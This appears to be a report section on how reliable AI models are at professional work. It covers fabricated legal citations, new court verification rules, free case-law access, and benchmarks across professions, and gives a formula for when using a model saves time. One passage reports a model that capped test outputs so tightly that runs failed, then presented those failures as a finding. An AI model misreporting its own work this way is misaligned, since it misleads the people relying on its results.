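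Automatic checkers could also encourage people to skip checking citations themselves. After dismissing 30 false alarms, people may dismiss the next warning without looking, and they may assume that a brief with no warnings has no errors. One simple safeguard is to paste the supporting sentence from each opinion next to the statement it supports. This takes time, but nobody can do it honestly without opening the case, and a colleague can review the result quickly.

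### What courts require

The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) changed its rules so that, from 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers people without lawyers and applies whether or not the signer used AI. Judges can impose sanctions for violations after hearing from the signer. The court also barred Florida's state courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification requirements, which had varied from court to court.

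The signer also represents that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause on authorities has no such qualification, so someone who honestly believes that a fake case is real still breaks the rule, though a judge may choose not to punish them. The rule doesn't define "accurately cited", so it is less clear whether citing a real case for a point it does not support also breaks the rule.

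Judge Berger's order *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the federal court in Jacksonville, Florida, requires everyone who files to certify either that they did not use generative AI or that a human reviewed whatever it drafted. In western Texas, Gonzalez (2026) requires disclosure of AI use, independent verification, and a statement that using AI did not expose confidential information to anyone unauthorised. Yeary (2026) lists similar orders from judges in New York, Pennsylvania and California.

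Entire court systems are also starting to require checks. Connecticut's state judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify citations and evidence that AI produced, and warn that violations could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is considering a verification rule, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). Federal judges in eastern Virginia instead handle the problem case by case, according to Mondaq's *Evolving Guidance on AI in EDVA Filings*.

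In *Ayinde*, the High Court told English lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources. It listed the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as lawyers are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work. The court wanted senior lawyers, such as managing partners, to take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply.

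In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended against making lawyers declare their use of AI in ordinary legal arguments. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* explains that lawyers would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing duties. Witnesses would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, so that the evidence stays in their own words. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the council also wants urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers.

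A certificate reminds people to check, but someone can sign it without checking. An article in the National Law Review argues for a more practical requirement, a hyperlink to every cited authority. In 2020 New York's Commercial Division, a group of state courts for business disputes, authorised its judges to require this. The filer would have to find each case to link to it, and a judge could open it with one click. But a link can't show that the case supports the argument, and a link to Westlaw is of little use to someone without a subscription.

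### Free access to case law

Court opinions in the United States are in the public domain, but no single site offers them all for free. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search, and CourtListener has gaps and doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Liu and colleagues argue that free access to all case law would help people and automatic checkers.

Their results partly support this. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. Those flags make up less than a tenth of GPT-5's false alarms and about a fifth of Claude Code's, based on the false-alarm estimate above. A complete free database would therefore remove only some of the false alarms, though page numbers in every opinion would make pincites much easier to check.

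Liu and colleagues note that the Canadian nonprofit CanLII publishes judgments from all the country's courts for free, with generally complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But free access helps only people who think to check, and Macintosh Zheng's count shows that invented cases still reach Canadian courts, mostly from people without lawyers.

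## Deciding how far to rely on a model in different professions

The procedure for checking a brief can't be applied directly to other work, since a tax return has no citations to look up and no opposing lawyer checks a diagnosis for mistakes. Four questions help in deciding how far to trust a model with any professional task.

1. Can someone check the result without redoing the work?
2. How soon would an error show?
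3. Who bears the harm?
4. Can anyone undo it?

The table gives typical answers. They are rough, because tasks within one field can differ a lot.

| Field | Checking without redoing the work | When an error shows | Who bears the harm | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Often possible, by running tests | Seconds for a crash, months or years for a security flaw | Users and the company | Usually easy, except for leaked data |
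| Law | Possible for citations and quotations, not for omitted authority | Weeks if the other side checks, otherwise perhaps never | The client | A lawyer can correct a brief, but a missed deadline may be final |
| Medicine | Often impossible without thinking the case through again | Hours to years | The patient | Sometimes impossible |
| Tax and accounting | Possible for calculations, harder for which rule applies | Months or years, often in an audit | The taxpayer | Usually possible by amending the return, perhaps with a penalty |
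| Consulting | Possible for references and sums, not for recommendations | Months or years, perhaps never | The client and people its decisions affect | A refund is easy, but reversing a policy is hard |
| Academic research | Possible for references, but results may need a repeat of the study | Months or years | Other researchers and people who act on the findings | A journal can retract a paper, but others may have built on it |
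| Journalism | Possible if the sources are public | Hours or days for a widely read story | Readers and people in the story | A correction reaches only some readers |

### Evidence from five other fields

Models can do badly even at tasks that should suit them, such as calculating tax, where every return has a right answer. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock, Molisee and colleagues gave models all the information they needed for 51 simplified American tax returns. The best models got fewer than a third of the returns right. They misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged who was eligible for tax breaks. An accountant could have caught most of these errors by entering the same figures into ordinary tax software. Current agents that can run such software should do much better than these 2025 models.

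Medical advice is harder to check. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for help, using specialist doctors' judgments of the possible actions. The worst made errors that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases, although the best models were safer than general doctors. Omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test, made up 77% of the harmful errors. A doctor can spot a dangerous dose by reading the answer, but has to think through the case again to notice a missing test.

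Patients are in a worse position to check a model's answers. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used other sources, such as a web search. A model's score on a medical test therefore doesn't show how well its users will do.

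Consulting has a case much like *Mata*. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partly refund the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a review of automated penalties in the welfare system. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research papers that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher, noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed its use of a model and kept the same recommendations. Those recommendations may have been sound, but looking up the references could not have shown this.

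Scientists also cite papers that don't exist. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In January 2026 it reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them (1%). The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That defence is more reasonable for a scientific paper than for a court filing, because a paper's results usually rest on its own experiments, while a legal argument often rests on the cited case. ICLR, another large conference, hired GPTZero to check its submissions.

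For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, so they have some interest in the result. But no editor checks the answers before an ordinary reader sees them, and few readers will open the sources.

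These percentages can't rank the professions, because each study used different models, tasks and definitions of an error. Three larger tests allow better comparisons.

### GDPval

To create the *GDPval* test, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, accounting, nursing and software development, to write tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Other experts then compared a model's result with a human's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human on 47.6% of the tasks.

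Graders usually preferred software development work by both Claude and GPT-5 to work by humans, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Claude also matched or outperformed humans on tasks typical of editors and of officials who manage government grants.

The test shows whether a model can produce one good piece of work from full instructions. It is much weaker evidence about particular occupations, because the graded set has only five tasks for each. Experts agreed with each other just 71% of the time. Real assignments are also vaguer than the test's. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

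### APEX-Agents

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) compared professions more directly by testing eight models on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, with 160 tasks in each. Each agent worked in a simulated office with email, spreadsheets and about 166 files, and passed a task only if it met every criterion.

| Profession | Best score | Average of eight models | Criteria per task | Experts' estimate of hours per task |
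|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 27.3% | 17.8% | 2.93 | 1.36 |
| Corporate law | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.57 | 2.40 |
| Management consulting | 22.7% | 12.3% | 4.68 | 1.69 |

Models scored almost the same in law as in banking, even though banking tasks more often require a single number, which is easy to check. Banking also had an advantage because its tasks had fewer criteria. If the criteria were independent, the best scores would mean that a model met 64% of them in banking, 74% in law and 73% in consulting. This overcorrects for the number of criteria, because criteria tend to pass or fail together, but it suggests that law was no harder for these models than banking.

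However, the legal tasks did not test research, because Vidgen and colleagues supplied every file an agent needed and turned off web search. An agent could therefore do well without knowing whether a case was good law.

The models are also a year old. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) says its scores on these tasks are not directly comparable with the public ranking, which uses newer software and lets models reason for as long as possible. A higher score from a different set-up may not mean the model is better.

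### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as animated adverts, floor plans and data analysis. Human graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise may come from better tools. For the July results, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise its drafts.

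The index measures how often an agent can finish a whole project that someone once paid for, but it gives no score for lawyers or doctors. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve dealing with people and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. The index therefore underrepresents tasks whose errors show up late, which are the riskiest tasks to rely on a model for.

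### Does checkability explain the differences?

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on routine work at Epoch AI, the research organisation where they work. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Every piece of work would still have needed revision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later found that these two models also fell short of the standard for Epoch's employees.

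Code can run and still lead to a wrong conclusion. In one example, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but capped the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Other results don't fit the idea that models do better at work that can be checked automatically. Tax returns have exact answers, yet models in 2025 got most of them wrong. Editing has no automatic test, but Claude did well at it in GDPval. Progress on the Remote Labor Index is the hardest to explain, because no program can decide whether a client will like an advert.

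Even an inaccurate model grader may be good enough to guide progress there. The Center for AI Safety built one that estimated success rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, while human graders put them at 6.25% and 8.3%. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order. In reinforcement learning, a grader that scores every attempt too high can still show which attempts are better. However, ranking whole models is easier than ranking attempts by one model, and the companies have not disclosed whether they train on such work with model graders.

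Checkability is also hard to separate from four other explanations.

**Training data.** The clearest evidence for this explanation is Alrajeh's finding that models knew the European data protection law far better than the Saudi one. The European law is discussed far more widely online. Ease of checking can't account for the gap, since anyone can check answers about either law by reading it. But the amount of text can't explain everything, because models still invent court opinions, which are also plentiful.

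Transformer suggests that models do well at software development because AI developers want to automate their own jobs. Thomson Reuters trained a model to be better at law, which made it worse at coding, so a company can shift a model's strengths. But investment depends partly on how easily results can be checked, because a test lets a company see sooner whether its money has helped.

In GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, legal and finance tasks are pass-or-fail by default. This makes a model look worse in law than in a field that gives partial credit, even if its work is equally good. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) switched to partial credit to get more information from these two "extremely difficult" fields. But grading can't fully explain the differences between fields. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, at 19.3%,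 and still call it bad at software engineering, so a model can do badly even in a field with many automatic tests.

**Private sources.** Models did far worse on *Legal Research Bench* when they could not search. In APEX-Agents, where the agents had every file they needed, law scored about as well as banking. Much of law's apparent difficulty may therefore come from finding sources. But access alone isn't enough. In the news study, assistants that could search the web still had serious problems with their sources.

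Checkability probably explains part of the gap between fields, but these studies can't show how much. A better experiment would train two copies of the same model on equal amounts of legal work, one on tasks with an answer key and the other on tasks that experts grade. Both would then be tested on new tasks of both kinds, graded equally strictly. If checkability matters most, the first copy should improve much more.

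### When a model saves time

Even if checkability explained none of the differences in scores, it would still matter to anyone deciding whether to use a model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries a model once, reviews the result and does the work personally if it isn't good enough:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

*T* is the average total time, *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and *H* is the time the expert needs without a model. In GDPval, a review took 109 minutes on average, and an expert working without a model took 404 minutes. GPT-5 took less than five minutes and beat the human 39% of the time, so the total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, which raises the total to 464 minutes, so the expert would have been faster without it.

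With these review times, a model needs a success rate of at least 28% to save any time. Once it succeeds often, most of the remaining work is checking, so better models make easy checking more valuable. At a 90% success rate, the total would be about 154 minutes, including 109 minutes of review. If the expert could check the result in ten minutes instead, the total would fall to about 55 minutes.

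The formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They asked experts to rate the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and about 3% of these failures, or at most 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Using GPT-5 saved about $54 per task on average. If reviewers missed every catastrophic failure, an average loss of about $3,000 from each would cancel the saving. If they missed one in ten, the average loss from each missed failure would have to be about $30,000. A lawyer who misses the deadline on a serious injury claim could easily cost the client more than that.

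Reviewing may also get harder as models improve, because if simple errors become rarer, a larger share of the remaining ones will be those that a quick lookup can't catch. Artificial Analysis still found material hallucinations in Fable 5.2's legal work, so Mollick's (2026) view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations is too optimistic for law.

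A lawyer can reduce the risk by choosing which parts of a job to hand over. A model could draft a timeline of the case with a page reference for each event, and a colleague could check each entry against the file in seconds. Someone would still have to read the file for events the model left out. Whether the deadline for a claim has passed deserves a lawyer's own research, because the model's answer may look complete but omit the one court decision that matters, and a mistake may leave the client unable to sue.
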